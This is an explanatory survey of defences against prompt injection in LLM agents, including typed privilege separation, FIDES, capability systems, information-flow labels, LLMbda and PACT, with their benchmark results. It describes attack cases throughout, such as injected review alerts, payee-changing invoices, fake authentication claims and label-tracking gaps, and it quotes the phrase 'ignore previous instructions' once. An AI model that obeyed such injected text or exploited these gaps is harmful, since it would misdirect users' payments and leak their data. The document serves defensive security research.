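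Willison's original post allowed one exception. If the quarantined model only sorts text into fixed categories, ordinary code can check that its answer is one of them and pass it on. FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, can handle the meeting request this way. A quarantined model answers yes or no when asked whether an email requests a meeting, and the privileged model reads that answer. If the answer is yes, a second query extracts the details into a variable that stays hidden. The version they tested did not enforce such answer formats because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them, so its scores don't measure this technique.

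### Four permitted types

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) turned the exception into a general method. The quarantined model may send the privileged model four types of value: integers, floating-point numbers, Booleans (true or false) and choices from a list that the developer wrote in advance. It may combine several values in one message, but the developer caps the length of any array. Free text may pass only when hidden inside an opaque variable. The model provider's structured-output feature enforces the format. Messages from the privileged model to the quarantined model need no such limits, since the quarantined model cannot choose actions.

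Jacob and colleagues reason that an instruction needs some free text, which a number does not provide. A developer can also vet every item on a fixed list beforehand. A choice from a list of n items carries at most log₂ n bits of information. The bug-fixing agent in their study assigns each piece of suspicious code one of eight roles, such as "region suspected to contain the bug", so each choice carries at most 3 bits. Even an attacker who fully controls the quarantined model can use that field only to pick one of the eight roles. Costa and colleagues also rank types by how much information they can carry, from a Boolean, which carries one bit, to a string, which has no limit.

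But these messages are safe only partly because they carry few bits. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a proposal that a coding agent should see outside documentation only as a formal description, with method names of at most 30 characters. Willison doubts that this limit is short enough, because a method name can read like an order. A name of 30 letters, digits and underscores can carry about 179 bits. The bug-fixing agent describes each region by a file number, a role, a first line and a last line. In a repository of 4,096 files of up to 4,096 lines each, a description carries up to 39 bits, so five regions can carry more information than the method name. The name is still riskier, because the privileged model reads it as words but reads the numbers as places in the code.

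How safe numbers are therefore depends partly on how the receiving model interprets them. A long enough list of numbers could encode text, so Jacob and colleagues limit the length of arrays. A single integer with no upper limit could carry just as much, so the developer should also set a range. In Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent, for example, scores run only from 0 to 10.

### Three agents with and without the restriction

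The shopping agent works in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. A user describes what they want, and the agent searches, opens product pages and buys something. Strangers write the reviews, so a quarantined model reads each review separately and returns scores for how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant the review is. The privileged model sees the median of each score, the number of reviews and the rest of the page. Jacob and colleagues ran 500 requests five times each and required full marks in three of the five runs. In the attack, one review of the right product ended with a fake safety alert ordering the agent to leave the page.

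Jacob and colleagues tested the calendar agent, which arranges meetings by email, on 100 pairs of simulated people. The quarantined model reads the other person's emails and returns a list of proposed times, each chosen from fixed one-hour slots. It also places a description of the meeting in an opaque variable. The privileged model compares the times with the user's calendar, and another model, which never receives the incoming emails, writes the reply. The attacker asked for the user's whole calendar, and the attack succeeded if a marker phrase from the private entries appeared in an outgoing email.

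The bug-fixing agent worked on 180 GitHub issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. Its quarantined model reads the bug report, explores a copy of the code and returns a typed message with a bug category, the expected difficulty of the fix and a list of suspicious regions of code. A planning model sees only this message and a clean copy of the code, and writes three plans in prose. A quarantined judge, which has read the bug report, picks the best plan but returns only its number. The privileged model then writes the fix from the typed message and the winning plan. In the attack, the bug report ended with a request for an unrelated file.

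| Agent | Acting model | Task success without defence | Task success with defence | Attack success without defence | Attack success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

The zeros are expected, because the design kept the injected sentences from reaching a model that could act on them. Jacob and colleagues measured them mainly to check that the software worked as intended. Each study used one fixed attack text, and none of the texts tried to make the quarantined model return harmful values.

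The restriction's effect on usefulness varied by task. Proposed meeting times fit into a list of slots, and the calendar agent lost no usefulness. Bug reports are harder to compress, and the defended bug-fixing agent fixed 81 bugs instead of 123, a loss of about a third. Jacob and colleagues attribute this loss to the importance of natural-language context in real bug reports. They also needed considerable testing to settle on a message format for this agent.

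The shopping result is weaker evidence that the restriction doesn't reduce performance. WebShop has no reviews of its own, so Jacob and colleagues had GPT-4o write some, but the score still depended on whether the purchase matched the requested features and price. An agent that ignored the reviews might have scored about as well.

The guarantee also covers only text that the developer has identified as untrusted. The shopping agent still reads product descriptions as ordinary text, so it has no protection against a dishonest seller. The calendar agent copies the hidden meeting description into the user's calendar. If a later run reads that entry as trusted text, the attacker's words will reach the agent. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models a similar reported attack, in which ChatGPT saved an instruction from a web page or document to its long-term memory and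 then followed it in later conversations.

### False values and instructions

Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading inputs from their threat model. They acknowledge that an attacker could make the quarantined model report irrelevant information, but they consider this distinct from prompt injection.

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) shows the difference with an example in which a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. The paper compares this agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan and reads the invoice as data, but never obeys instructions in it. If a line in the invoice tells the agent to change the payee to Mallory, an agent that obeys will pay Mallory. The reference agent would also pay Mallory if the payee field named her, so the instruction gives the attacker nothing that a false value would not. An instruction to also pay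 Mallory £1,000, or to delete the email afterwards, is different because no invoice could make the reference agent do either.

A false value changes an action that was already in the plan, while an injected instruction can add a new one. Dongol's criterion, relative integrity, rejects only behaviour that the reference agent could never produce, so it accepts the changed payee even though the user loses the money. The plan is vulnerable because it pays whomever the invoice names, and only a check on the payee would fix that.

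Typed messages give less protection than a fixed plan, because the privileged model still chooses its actions after reading them. A false line number can send the bug-fixing agent to the wrong file, and a false score can make the shopping agent reject a good product. But the attacker can't use either value to ask for something unrelated to the task.

How much an attacker gains by corrupting a value depends on what they could have achieved through dishonest content alone. A reviewer who manipulates the quarantined model into returning a score of 0 could have written a scathing review instead. The attacker is limited to one score because each review gets its own query. If one query covered all the reviews, a single injected review could set every score. Taking the median further limits the attacker's influence, since a few extreme scores barely move it when there are many reviews. Willison's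 post on design patterns describes a similar arrangement for finding this month's invoices, in which a separate sub-agent reads each file and answers only whether it is relevant.

The reasoning fails when the value is supposed to be a check on the attacker. Dongol describes a support desk that must authenticate customers before discussing their orders. The plan gives a quarantined model the customer's email and the credential on file, and uses it to check whether the email contains that credential. An attacker who doesn't know the credential writes that the desk has already verified them, and the model returns "yes". That output is a single bit of the correct type, and the plan sends the order details. An honest customer could have obtained them only by supplying the right credential.

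Dongol's repair has ordinary code, instead of the model, compare the credential in the email with the one on file. The model only extracts whatever credential the email contains and no longer sees the stored one. An attacker who can't supply the right credential therefore gains nothing by manipulating the extraction. Dongol used the proof checker Isabelle to prove that this repair works however the model behaves.

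In recorded games of Tensor Trust, where players write prompts to guard an account with a secret access code, real models made the same mistake. Dongol found 43 defences that accepted the same 18-character input, which described a correct password but wasn't one. These defences were selected because they failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often such checks fail.

Screening the text for instructions does not solve this problem either, because a false claim need not contain an instruction. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tests this with 8,400 emails. Pairs of emails share the same professional text except for one clause, which in one version falsely says that the user gave an authorisation. Prompt Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, scored 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The classifier received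 only the email, which cannot show what the user authorised.

Enforcing a type does little to make a value correct, even without an attacker. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) compares ordering agents that had to follow a schema with agents that only had a prompt describing the format. The strongest model tested produced orders with the right meaning 81.3% of the time with the schema and 83.0% without it, a difference within the margin of error. The schema did reduce the share of unsafe outputs for one smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 13.3% to 8.3%.

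### A converter that an attacker may manipulate

*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa et al., 2025) applies typed messages to conversations between agents. A user's assistant might negotiate with a travel company's agent, whose messages can mix useful offers with pressure and hidden instructions. The assistant can't plan every step in advance, because its next move depends on the replies.

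Their design places a language converter between the two agents. A language model first rewrites each incoming message as a set of named fields, such as a hotel's star rating and price per night. A program then checks every field and removes anything that the specification for that kind of task doesn't permit. Some fields, such as hotel names, have to hold text, so the program replaces each name with an identifier such as `hotel_3` and restores the original when the assistant replies. If a hotel's name is "ignore previous instructions", the assistant sees only the identifier.

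An attacker may manipulate the converting model, since it reads the raw message. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the program catches any error or manipulation the model lets through. The program does catch invalid fields and stray text, but it can't catch false values. If the travel agent quotes 145 euros a night and the model writes 45, the program accepts it as a valid price. The travel agent gains little from this, though, because it could have quoted 45 euros itself.

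The specifications contain 112 to 217 fields, depending on the domain. A language model derived them from harmless conversations so that requests typical of attacks would not become permitted fields. In one test, an external agent asked for prescription details under the pretext of a medical compatibility check. The specification had no field for this request, so the request never reached the assistant.

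Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the design on ConVerse, a benchmark of 864 attacks in travel, property and insurance. GPT-5 judged the outcomes against written criteria. When GPT-5 was also the assistant in the travel tasks, attempts to manipulate its choices or actions succeeded 55.3% of the time without protection and 1.1% with the converter. The assistant covered 94.5% of the required sub-goals with the converter, compared with 95.4% without it.

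The converter was less effective at protecting private information, because an assistant may reveal too much when answering a valid question. Attempts to extract private information succeeded 88.5% of the time without protection and 20.7% with the converter. Adding another component, which makes personal data less specific before the assistant sees it, reduced this to 7.8%.

Restricting message types did not stop every attack. About three-quarters of the remaining security failures involved steering the user's preferences, mostly in insurance, where the external agent proposed real products or add-ons that the user didn't need. The types allowed these proposals because they were valid messages about the task. In the other quarter, the assistant made a mistake without any help from the external agent, such as emailing a manager the user's holiday details when asked only to say that the user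 would be unavailable.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also exclude invented data, such as fictitious prices and ratings. They concede that the converter may make such data more dangerous, because it removes the pushy language that might have made the assistant suspicious of a fraudulent offer. They respond that markets have long handled fraud through booking confirmations, legal liability and reputation. This is reasonable for hotels, but as they acknowledge, not every future network of agents will have such institutions.

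### What the tests leave open about gates

Type-directed privilege separation and the language converter both protect an agent from the text it reads. Neither Jacob and colleagues nor Abdelnabi and colleagues tested their design as a gate on tool arguments. They also didn't measure how many dangerous calls such a gate would miss or how many harmless ones it would block. The low attack rates therefore can't be used to estimate a gate's reliability.

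*CapLite* (2026), a defence for agents built on small models, restricts how some arguments get their values. It extracts candidate values from the material the agent has read. For fields such as recipients, accounts and amounts, it keeps only candidates that match the user's request. A model then picks a candidate by its identifier instead of writing the value. Injected text can't redirect an email to an address the user didn't state. But the body of the email is still free text, so enforcing a policy on its content requires something that can read it.

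## Capabilities and information-flow labels

A gate can settle some questions about a tool call without reading the text inside it. The system around the model can record which files the agent may write to and where each value came from, and whoever wrote a web page can't edit those records. Computer security has long kept such records with capabilities, which tie permissions to the references a program uses, and labels, which mark data with how far to trust it and who may see it.

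### The confused deputy

According to *Early Capability Architectures*, Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966 in a design for a computer that many people would share. Each running program has a list of capabilities. Each capability points to one object, such as a region of memory, and specifies what the program may do with it. The program refers to an object by its position in the list, so it cannot refer to an object that isn't on the list.

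A capability scheme fails if programs can write their own capabilities. An unfinished machine begun at the University of Chicago in 1967 kept capabilities in registers and memory regions separate from ordinary data. A user's program could copy a capability but not edit it. File names lack this protection because anyone can type one.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a problem with identifying files by name. Tymshare, which sold computer time, had a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. One user gave the compiler that name for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission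 to write to files in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence. Its programmers intended it to use the user's authority for debugging output and the licence for statistics, but it could not specify to the operating system which one applied. Forbidding the name BILL would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and forbidding the whole directory would have blocked users who were allowed to write there. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but Hardy reports that some applications soon needed more than two.

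In a capability system, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging file. A user without permission to write to BILL would have no capability for it to supply, and typing its name would not get the compiler to write to it.

An agent that acts on a name from a web page is in much the same position as the compiler. Suppose a user asks an agent to save notes in the file that a project's page recommends, and the page names the file where the user keeps passwords. The file system receives a single request from a program with permission to write there, so it can't tell that the name came from the page's author and the authority from the user. If the file tool accepted only capabilities, the name alone would not give access to the file, and the agent could write only to the files the user had provided for the task.

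This remedy is weaker for an agent than for a compiler, though. The compiler's code fixes which capability goes with which output, whereas a model chooses each time, and injected text can influence the choice. An agent with capabilities for two mailboxes can still send a message to the wrong one. Users also want agents to open files that an email mentions by name. Some component then has to exchange the name for a capability, and it must again determine whose authority to use.

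In work on agents, including Google DeepMind's CaMeL, "capability" can also mean metadata attached to a value, such as where the value came from and who may read it. This metadata is a label, because a gate checks it when deciding whether to allow a call, but it doesn't itself grant access.

### How labels combine

Systems for information-flow control attach a label to each piece of data and calculate labels for anything derived from it. In 1976 Dorothy Denning proposed arranging the labels in a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a least upper bound, called their join. The notation ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ means that data labelled ℓ₁ may flow to a place labelled ℓ₂. If a program computes z from x and y, then z receives the join of their labels:

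ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

The simplest lattice for integrity has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), with T ⊑ U. The join of T and U is U, so a summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted. The simplest lattice for confidentiality lets public data flow to secret places but not the reverse. A system can track both integrity and confidentiality by giving each value a pair of labels.

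Confidentiality labels can also list the people allowed to read something. The join is then the intersection of the lists. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, whose agent is answering emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the label

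{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

and the gate won't let the agent send it to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco in, the result would have been {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out. No attacker is involved here, and the gate doesn't need to recognise a sales figure.

The tool that fetches an email labels it based on its source, so the email's wording can't change the label. An email from an untrusted source stays untrusted even if the sender writes that it can be trusted. The enforcement layer's decisions therefore depend on sources being labeled correctly.

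### Noninterference

The classic guarantee that labels aim to provide is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982. Consider an observer who can see only data labelled n or below. Write x ∼ₙ y if two inputs look the same to this observer. A deterministic program P satisfies noninterference if, for every n and every pair of inputs,

x ∼ₙ y ⟹ P(x) ∼ₙ P(y)

In words, changing inputs that the observer can't see never changes the outputs that the observer sees. For confidentiality, this means that secrets don't affect public outputs, and for integrity, that untrusted inputs don't affect trusted outputs. The condition for an email gate that can't be steered, G(r, b) = G(r, b′), is an instance of the integrity case, where the body is the untrusted input and the verdict is the trusted output.

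Noninterference is demanding because it covers indirect influence as well as copying. Suppose a program sends the message "rich!" whenever an account balance is above a threshold. The message contains no part of the balance, but anyone who receives it learns something about the balance. This is an implicit flow, whereas copying the balance into the message would be an explicit flow. Implicit flows occur throughout an agent's operation because it decides what to do next based on what it has read.

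### FIDES step by step

FIDES, the system from Costa and colleagues, combines labels with opaque variables. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize their three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack.

1. The conversation starts out trusted and public, since it contains only instructions from the developer and the user.
2. The planning model requests the emails. The tool returns them with labels on the separate fields, and the bodies are untrusted.
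3. FIDES compares each label with the conversation's label. It hides a field in a variable only if showing the field would make the conversation's label more restrictive, so the planning model can still read the trusted fields.
4. The planning model has a quarantined model summarise the hidden bodies. FIDES stores the summary in a new variable, labelled with the join of everything that went into it.
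5. The planning model writes a call that sends this variable to the colleague. FIDES inserts the summary and checks the labelled call against the policy before running it.

The policies build on two rules. One permits a consequential action only if the model chose it in a trusted context. The other permits a message only if every recipient may read the data in it. The call in step 5 satisfies the first rule because no untrusted text reached the planning model. The summary is still untrusted, but the policy can allow untrusted text in a message body while requiring a trusted recipient.

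The planning model can also read a hidden variable. This makes the conversation untrusted, so FIDES blocks any later call that requires a trusted context.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo using GPT-4o and compared it with a basic agent that puts every tool result straight into the conversation. The table gives the percentage of tasks each completed without an attack, averaged over five runs.

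| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, policy off | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, policy on | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, policy off | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, policy on | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With the policy on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent on average, and 16 points more when both used OpenAI's o1. With GPT-4o, FIDES did not complete more travel tasks than the basic agent. The policy allows many travel tools to run in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data leaks, so it did not reduce the basic agent's completion rate on those tasks, while GPT-4o often mishandled FIDES's variables.

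Without the policy, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With it, none succeeded against either. These counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues judged by hand not to be real successes, including three that AgentDojo had scored as successful against FIDES with the policy on. Across all the agents, some excluded cases were ones where the policy permitted what the attacker wanted, such as sending a Slack message without a link. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, but attackers could still have some influence within it.

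The labels were also unusually well suited to the test, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. No attack could therefore arrive through a field they had wrongly trusted. Developers don't know in advance which fields attackers will use. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES for the company's Agent Framework. In that version, a tool the developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public. An experimental feature in GitHub's MCP server labels everything from private repositories as trusted, including any malicious text a colleague has pasted into one.

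FIDES also guarantees less than noninterference. Costa and colleagues prove that it satisfies explicit secrecy, which prevents the agent from copying secrets into public places but doesn't prevent someone from inferring them from its choice of calls. They argue that full noninterference would essentially forbid the agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading a secret.

### What the LLMbda theorem covers

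Software that tracks labels can miss information flows. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, describe two gaps in CaMeL. In the first, a program sets a variable `rich` to true, then uses a second variable to reset it to false if the user's balance is low. When the balance is high, the resetting line never runs, so CaMeL doesn't mark `rich` as secret, even though its value now reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL then allows an email that depends on `rich`. The second gap is in the loop that retries a failed plan, which runs outside the label tracking. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it.

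To close such gaps, Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Its programs can send prompts to a model, fork or clear a conversation, and run code that the model writes. Every value has a label, and every step of a computation updates the labels. A proof checked in Lean shows that all LLMbda programs, including those that run model-written code, satisfy a form of noninterference. The proof covers the same interpreter that runs the agents, so nobody has to trust that a separate implementation matches it.

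The exact property is termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, and both adjectives weaken it. Take two inputs that look the same to an observer, and let μ and ν be the probabilities of each outcome the observer might see. These may add up to less than 1, because some runs never produce a result. The theorem guarantees a third set of probabilities ω, also adding up to at most 1, such that

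μ ≤ ω and ν ≤ ω for every outcome.

If both programs always finish, μ and ν must be identical. Otherwise they can differ by an amount that depends on d(μ) and d(ν), the probabilities of not finishing:

½ Σ |μ − ν| ≤ ½ (d(μ) + d(ν))

A "termination-insensitive" guarantee allows a secret to affect whether a run finishes, and a run that the gate blocks counts as unfinished. If the gate blocks a tenth of runs under each of two possible values of the secret, and nothing else stops them, the visible outcomes can differ by up to 10 percentage points. The bound is weakest for agents whose calls are often blocked. Anyone who can restart a blocked agent many times can collect a little information on each attempt.

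"Probabilistic" means that the theorem compares the odds of outcomes and doesn't guarantee the outcome of any single run. A model that reads only trusted text might still invent a wrong recipient, which is consistent with noninterference as long as the attacker's text doesn't change how often this happens. The proof that the interpreter is correct also assumes that the model's answers follow fixed probabilities given the conversation. A service with a hidden memory shared between conversations would violate this assumption.

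The tools' developer still has to label data sources correctly and put checks on sensitive actions. Garby and colleagues also treat every data source as part of the program. They acknowledge this as a limitation, since real tools communicate with systems outside the program.

### Two policies for the same email

The gate's designer must also decide which combinations of labels to forbid. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) compares two answers using FORGE, a gate that records which earlier events could have influenced each action. FORGE's policies are written in Datalog, a language for querying databases.

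In the email experiment, an agent based on GPT-4.1-mini summarised a document and emailed the summary. The harmless version used an internal quarterly report and an internal recipient. In the attack, an outside document contained instructions to send top-secret merger plans to an outside address.

One policy was Bell–LaPadula, a classic scheme for handling classified material. The agent may read files only up to its own clearance, and may email only people whose clearance is at least as high as its own. The other policy, called toxic flow, lets the agent read anything and blocks an email only when three conditions hold together:

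`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

This rule denies action a if it sends something outside, untrusted input may have influenced it, and sensitive data may have influenced it too.

Palumbo and colleagues ran five trials of each version. An agent with no gate, only a prompt telling it not to leak data, sent out the merger plans every time. Neither policy let the plans out in any trial, and the agent completed the harmless task every time. A run took 7.6 to 11.1 seconds on average with the gate and 5.3 without it.

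With only five trials, attacks that got through 45% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of all being blocked. The result is more credible than this suggests, because each rule blocks every such email as long as the labels are right. The trials mainly check that the software applies the rules correctly. Both policies had perfect scores, so the trials can't show which is better, but applying the rules to other emails reveals large differences. The table assumes an agent with top-secret clearance.

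| What the agent has read | Recipient | Bell–LaPadula | Toxic flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public files only | Outsider without clearance | Block | Allow |
| Secret files, nothing untrusted | Outsider without clearance | Block | Allow |
| Secret files and an untrusted page | Outsider without clearance | Block | Block |
| Secret files and an untrusted page | Employee with a lower clearance | Block | Allow |

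Bell–LaPadula prevents this agent from sending even a public press release to a journalist. Toxic flow allows the press release, but it also lets the agent send the journalist secrets by mistake, as long as nothing untrusted was involved.

### Labels that only accumulate

Any text a model has read could affect anything it writes next, so a cautious gate gives the model's output the join of all the labels in the conversation. Joins can only make labels more restrictive, so the agent is allowed to do less the longer it works. One untrusted email makes everything the model writes afterward untrusted, and a morning of reading emails from different people may shrink the list of permitted readers to the user alone.

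This is why, in Costa and colleagues' tests, the basic agent could no longer complete most of its Slack tasks once the policy was turned on, even without an attack. Palumbo and colleagues also ran AgentDojo, repeating the user's request to the model. The agent completed 83.7% of tasks without their gate and 33.2% under an information-flow policy. Under a provenance-based policy, it completed 62.5%, and successful attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Microsoft lists the same problem among the limitations of its release. One untrusted item makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops it.

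Opaque variables delay the problem by keeping untrusted text out of the conversation. Another approach, which Costa and colleagues mention but did not use, finds the messages that influence an answer and has the model answer again from those alone. The new answer needs only those messages' labels. Neither approach helps when the task depends on untrusted text, as when a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email.

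### Endorsement and declassification

Such tasks need an exception. Endorsement relabels untrusted data as trusted for some purpose, and declassification makes confidential data available to more people. Each exception gives up part of the guarantee, so each one needs authorisation. Published systems leave this to the user, a developer's rule or the planning model. Labels don't determine who should have this authority, so that choice requires judgment.

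Prudentia, an extension of FIDES, can ask the user to endorse untrusted content. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an emailed to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential action. If the agent reads the list without an endorsement, its conversation becomes untrusted and the user has to approve ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the agent can carry out all ten without asking again. Prudentia's planning model has access to the policies and chooses whether to request an endorsement. On AgentDojo, this reduced the number of human interventions by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES.

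These savings depend on endorsements being correct. Kolluri and colleagues measured the savings without attacks and assumed that the user would approve every request in a successful run. If the email hides an eleventh item, one careless endorsement lets the agent act on it, whereas a user approving individual calls would have another chance to notice it.

Randori is an agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in LLMbda. Its planning model tests its code on an artificial version of the user's data until the code works, then runs it on the real data. The model can include endorsements in the code, but it writes them before any real untrusted data could influence it. On AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs. In Garby and colleagues' reruns, CaMeL completed 32 with its policy off and 18 with it on. With two of the other models tested, removing endorsements reduced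 Randori's completed runs from 36 to 30 and from 31 to 26, although 48 runs are too few to measure such differences precisely.

Two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, the attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the plan had endorsed the new contents. The total overstates how thoroughly the defence was tested. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call or file read that the plan would never contain, so planning in advance was generally enough to stop the attack. The other 47 combinations, which accounted for 423 runs, were the main test of the labels.

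A second theorem in LLMbda shows that endorsing data, even carelessly, can't weaken the protection of secrets, because endorsement changes only the integrity part of a label. The attacker who replaced the file could redirect a payment but couldn't use the endorsement to get around the confidentiality rules.

Declassification is harder to grant in advance. Kolluri and colleagues left it out of Prudentia because the decision to reveal private data depends heavily on the situation, and they preferred to ask about each call. Microsoft's example policy for posting to a Teams channel requires asking only in some cases. It allows the message if the agent chose to post while its context was trusted, even if that shares data more widely. Otherwise, the message goes through if everyone in the channel is allowed to read the content. If not, a person sees who would gain access and decides.

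## Checking each argument by its role and origin

A label on a conversation shows that the agent has read untrusted text, but many harmless calls depend on such text. In the email example, the user wants the web page to determine the summary's content, but not its recipient. If the gate judges the whole call by whether untrusted text influenced any part of it, it must either block every web page summary meant for the boss or let an attacker use the page to redirect the email.

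*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate called PACT (Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts) that checks each argument separately. PACT records which sources contributed to each value (its provenance). It then checks whether those sources are allowed to determine that kind of argument, rather than trying to recognise malicious text.

### Roles, trust levels and contracts

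Every argument has one of six roles, which describe what it does in the call.

| Role | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Target | Recipients, web addresses, file paths, accounts |
| Command | Shell commands, queries that change data |
| Credential | Passwords, tokens, API keys |
| Content | Message bodies, summaries, reports |
| Selector | Identifiers and filters that pick out an object |
| Control | Flags that change behaviour, such as "overwrite" |

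Targets, commands and credentials are authority-bearing. An argument's role isn't always clear from its name. For example, `query` is content in a search tool, but in a database tool it may be a command that changes records.

Every value has one of four trust levels:

TRUSTED > USER > TOOL_OUTPUT > EXTERNAL

Constants from the agent's own framework are TRUSTED, and anything from the user's instructions is USER. Structured results from internal tools are TOOL_OUTPUT. Web pages, emails, retrieved files and responses from outside services are EXTERNAL.

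Each tool has a contract that gives each argument's role, its minimum trust level, a set F of sources that must not contribute to its value, and any conditions that must hold before the call runs. By default, a target requires at least USER trust, a credential requires TRUSTED, and content may be EXTERNAL.

PACT gives each value a tag ⟨O, τ, B⟩, where O is the set of sources, τ is the trust level and B is the set of outstanding conditions. When the agent combines two values, PACT merges their tags:

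merge(⟨O₁, τ₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩

The result keeps every source and takes the lower trust level, much as a join of labels does. Before a tool runs, PACT goes through the arguments one by one. A value v passes if

τ(v) ≥ τ_min and O(v) ∩ F = ∅

and no conditions remain outstanding. If any argument fails, PACT blocks the call.

The set of sources is useful even though every value already has a trust level, because processing a value can raise that level. Suppose one tool fetches a web page and another reformats the text. The reformatted text may count as TOOL_OUTPUT, which is higher than EXTERNAL. Its set of sources still includes the web page, so a contract that forbids web pages will catch it.

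### The email example, harmless and hijacked

Suppose the user's request gives the boss's address as `boss@company.com`. Under the contract for `send_email`, the recipient is a target and must have the origin USER, while the body is content and may have the origin EXTERNAL.

In the harmless run, the model copies the recipient from the user's request and writes the body using both the request and the page. In the hijacked run, it takes the recipient from an instruction hidden in the page.

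| Run | Argument | Sources | Trust level | Minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Recipient | User | USER | USER | Pass |
| Harmless | Body | User, web page | min(USER, EXTERNAL) = EXTERNAL | EXTERNAL | Pass |
| Hijacked | Recipient | Web page | EXTERNAL | USER | Fail |
| Hijacked | Body | User, web page | min(USER, EXTERNAL) = EXTERNAL | EXTERNAL | Pass |

PACT sends the first email and blocks the second. It would also block a false address that the model copied from the page without following any instruction. As long as the tags are correct, the wording of the body can't change the verdict.

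The default thresholds are strict. If the user writes "my boss" and the agent looks up the address in a contacts tool, the address counts only as TOOL_OUTPUT, and PACT blocks the email. A developer can lower the threshold for that argument. The most detailed kind of PACT contract also allows a narrow form of endorsement, in which a trusted procedure issues a certificate for a value that has failed a check. The certificate covers only the requirement that failed and the roles named in the certificate, and the value keeps its original sources.

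### The separation theorem

Fan and colleagues prove that a type of gate they call a flat monitor can't match PACT on mixed calls. A flat monitor labels each tool high or low and blocks a call exactly when the tool's label is high and at least one argument falls below a fixed trust level. The researchers show that there is an environment in which contracts for each argument allow every harmless call and block every hijacked one, while every flat monitor makes at least one mistake.

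The proof needs only `send_email` and the two runs above. Both calls include an EXTERNAL body. If the flat monitor blocks calls with an EXTERNAL argument, it blocks the harmless email (a false positive), and if it allows them, it allows the hijacked email (a false negative). The contract distinguishes the two calls because it applies different minimums to the recipient and the body.

The proof is correct, but its result follows mostly from defining a flat monitor as one that can't take into account which argument is untrusted. Fan and colleagues describe FIDES as checking each call as a whole in this way, but Costa and colleagues explain that its policies can require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted body. The theorem is a good reason to write policies about individual arguments, but it doesn't show that PACT was the first system able to enforce them.

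### Tests with correct provenance supplied

The first experiments used oracle provenance, meaning the researchers supplied the correct tags. The 17 diagnostic scenarios involved email, messaging, files, code, calendars and calls to other services. The published error counts imply nine harmless calls and eight attacks.

| Gate | Harmless calls blocked (of 9) | Attacks allowed (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
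| None | 0 | 8 |
| FIDES, reimplemented | 3 | 5 |
| CaMeL, reimplemented | 6 | 0 |
| PACT | 0 | 0 |

The theorem predicts PACT's perfect score, because Fan and colleagues built the scenarios around mixed calls. They also reimplemented the two rival systems themselves, to compare enforcement rules rather than complete agents. In Costa and colleagues' own experiments, no attack broke FIDES's policy, so FIDES's five misses here may come from the reimplementation. These scores therefore can't be used to rank the original systems.

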